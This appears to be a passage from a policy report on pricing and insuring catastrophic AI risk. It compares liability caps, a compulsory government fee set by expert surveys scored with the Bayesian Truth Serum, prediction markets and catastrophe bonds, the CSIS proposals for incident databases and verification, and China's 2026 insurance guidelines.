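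| Rule | Developer with $50 billion | Developer with $100 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no cap | $14 million | $24 million |
| Strict liability, capped at $16 billion | $18 million | $18 million |

The liability cap benefits the public if the developer is fairly poor, but it subsidizes a rich developer. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before it sold shares, so a cap copied from nuclear power would shield it from most of what it could lose.

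Trout (2024) defends a much higher cap. A developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so he would set the cap well above those assets and require developers to carry insurance up to the cap. He also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would discourage AI development without making developers much more careful. His argument is reasonable in principle, but insurers don't sell anything close to $200 billion of cover, so the government might have to provide most of it. A cap low enough for private insurers to cover would subsidize the richest developers.

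Tran reports a broader objection that state-backed schemes make the public pay for losses while companies keep the profits. Countries might also compete to attract developers by offering the most generous terms. According to Tran, few scholars want the state to pay for everything, except where governments are deeply involved in the AI system or benefit directly from it.

### Charging for the government's share

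A government that charged the right fee for its backstop could avoid much of the subsidy, but governments haven't always tried to estimate that fee. The American government used to charge nuclear operators according to each plant's maximum power output, so an operator could pay less only by building a smaller plant.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government programme for developers of the largest models. A developer would pay a fee each time it trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. The government would estimate how costly each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a regular survey.

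The earlier developer, with $50 billion and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, expected to pay only $50 million a year in damages. If it trained one such model a year and the experts estimated the danger correctly, its fee would be $1 billion, the full expected harm. This fee would be easier to interpret than a private premium because it would include no commissions, profit or charge for capital. An outsider who knew the government's damage estimate could divide the fee by it to recover the experts' 0.1%.

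A developer would want to give the survey a low number, so Trout proposes a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose the survey asks whether a type of model has more than a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. Each expert answers yes or no and predicts how many of the others will say yes. If 30% say yes but the average prediction was 20%, the experts who said yes earn more because their answer was more common than predicted. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so experts should earn the most by answering honestly, provided they believe most of the others are honest too.

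Developers could still gain more from a lower fee than from the survey's rewards. Trout suggests raising the rewards or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. But under the second option, a developer could exaggerate the danger to make its rivals pay more. Trout hopes to limit both problems by surveying mostly independent experts, and he would fine anyone who colluded. He says the method needs more testing.

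Honest experts can also be wrong. If they estimated 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the fee would be $100 million, and if they estimated 1%, it would be $10 billion. An insurer that made the same mistake would eventually lose money or customers, but the experts surveyed would not have to pay for the disaster. The fee would also be less like insurance as the harm grew, because no government could compensate the victims of human extinction. Trout accepts that the programme could be seen as a tax.

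Prediction markets are another way to set the fee. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of two cents suggests a 2% chance. In a MATS research brief, Cristian Trout suggests adapting prediction markets or survey methods like the Bayesian Truth Serum to price a government backstop. He calls pricing the critical challenge in designing one. In his 2025 article, he wrote that prediction markets still needed considerable work before they could be used for this.

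Very unlikely events are hard for these markets to price. A contract on an event with a 0.1% chance should cost a tenth of a cent. But a trader who sold it at that price would have to set aside nearly $1 for a year to earn at most a tenth of a cent, while a safe investment might earn four cents. The price might therefore stay near four cents and make the disaster look 40 times as likely as it is. Paying interest on traders' deposits would reduce this error. Traders who correctly predicted the worst disasters might also never collect their winnings. A developer could also bet against a disaster to lower its own fee.

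Investors could trade the risk in other ways. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds. *Secondary Risk Markets*, a forum post, argues that insurers who disagree about a risk should be able to bet against each other until they agree on a price. A traded price could change within hours of an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, whereas most premiums change once a year. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond investors would discover much by themselves, because developers know far more about their models and someone would still have to pay to assess the risk.

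### CSIS's plan to collect data first

In September 2026, CSIS proposed four measures, three of which would give insurers and regulators better information before the government promised any money.

The first is a database of AI incidents at the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could report minor incidents confidentially, as pilots do with near misses, and would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. An Illinois law adopted in July 2026 already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within three days.

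Pooled data would make ordinary premiums more accurate. The insurer described earlier, with five claims in six months, could only estimate that its customers' yearly chance of a claim was between about 0.3% and 2.3%. If ten similar insurers shared their records and found 50 claims, the range would narrow to between about 0.7% and 1.3%. Pooled data would help less with catastrophes, which might produce no reports until the first one happened.

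The second measure is a working group of state insurance regulators and federal officials. It would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be, map the losses that businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI. In 2019, Lloyd's began requiring its insurers to state whether their policies covered cyber losses. CSIS illustrates the problem with a February 2026 ruling by a Delaware judge that more than 20 of Meta's insurers didn't have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

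The deadline would probably improve prices faster than CSIS's other proposals. Businesses that now pay nothing extra for silent cover would get either explicit AI cover or a clear exclusion. A business that knew its policy excluded AI could ask another insurer to quote a price for that cover.

The third measure is the federal backstop. CSIS prefers the nuclear model to the terrorism model in its detailed proposal, although the same report elsewhere calls for a terrorism-style backstop. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurers would cover about $500 million and a pool funded by the AI industry would cover losses in the low tens of billions before the government paid anything. Keeping the industry's money at risk would give a better price than a free government layer starting at $500 million, especially if the pool charged developers in advance according to their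 risk. A pool that collected money only after an accident, as the nuclear industry's does, would charge no premium.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but wait for data on losses before setting its terms. It says that if AI turns out to be easy to insure, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That may be true for taxpayers, but a free backstop would still affect prices, because it lowers what companies have to spend on protection from the day it takes effect, even if no disaster ever happens.

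CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations that check AI systems. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 for a voluntary pilot with up to five such organisations, starting in July 2027. Courts would have to give some weight to evidence that a company had passed the check. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would go further by having courts presume that a verified company isn't liable for the harms the check covers. The state laws and federal draft bill that CSIS describes cover audits, incident reports and verification, but don't make insurance compulsory.

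Legal protection of this kind could make premiums less accurate. Suppose a verified chatbot injures patients as often as before, but the law halves the number who win compensation. The insurer's expected claims fall from $10,000 to $5,000 and, by the formula used throughout, the premium falls from $16,000 to about $8,900. A chatbot without the legal protection that injured half as many patients would have the same premium. Premiums would be easier to interpret if a verification scheme gave insurers the test results without limiting what victims could claim.

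### China's approach

In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, according to CSIS. The guidelines name AI as a priority, along with fields such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. They also call for a national system of risk reserves, to be tested first in three regions. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells policies that cover copyright, portrait and reputation claims over AI-generated content.

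These measures are meant to make insurance easier to get so that companies adopt new technology faster. A Chinese business might therefore pay a low premium because its AI system is safe, because the reserve would absorb part of the loss, or because a state-controlled insurer is following government policy. Researchers could tell these explanations apart only if insurers published their claims and the government disclosed how much the reserve had paid. Without those figures, a fall in Chinese AI premiums would be weak evidence that AI had become safer.
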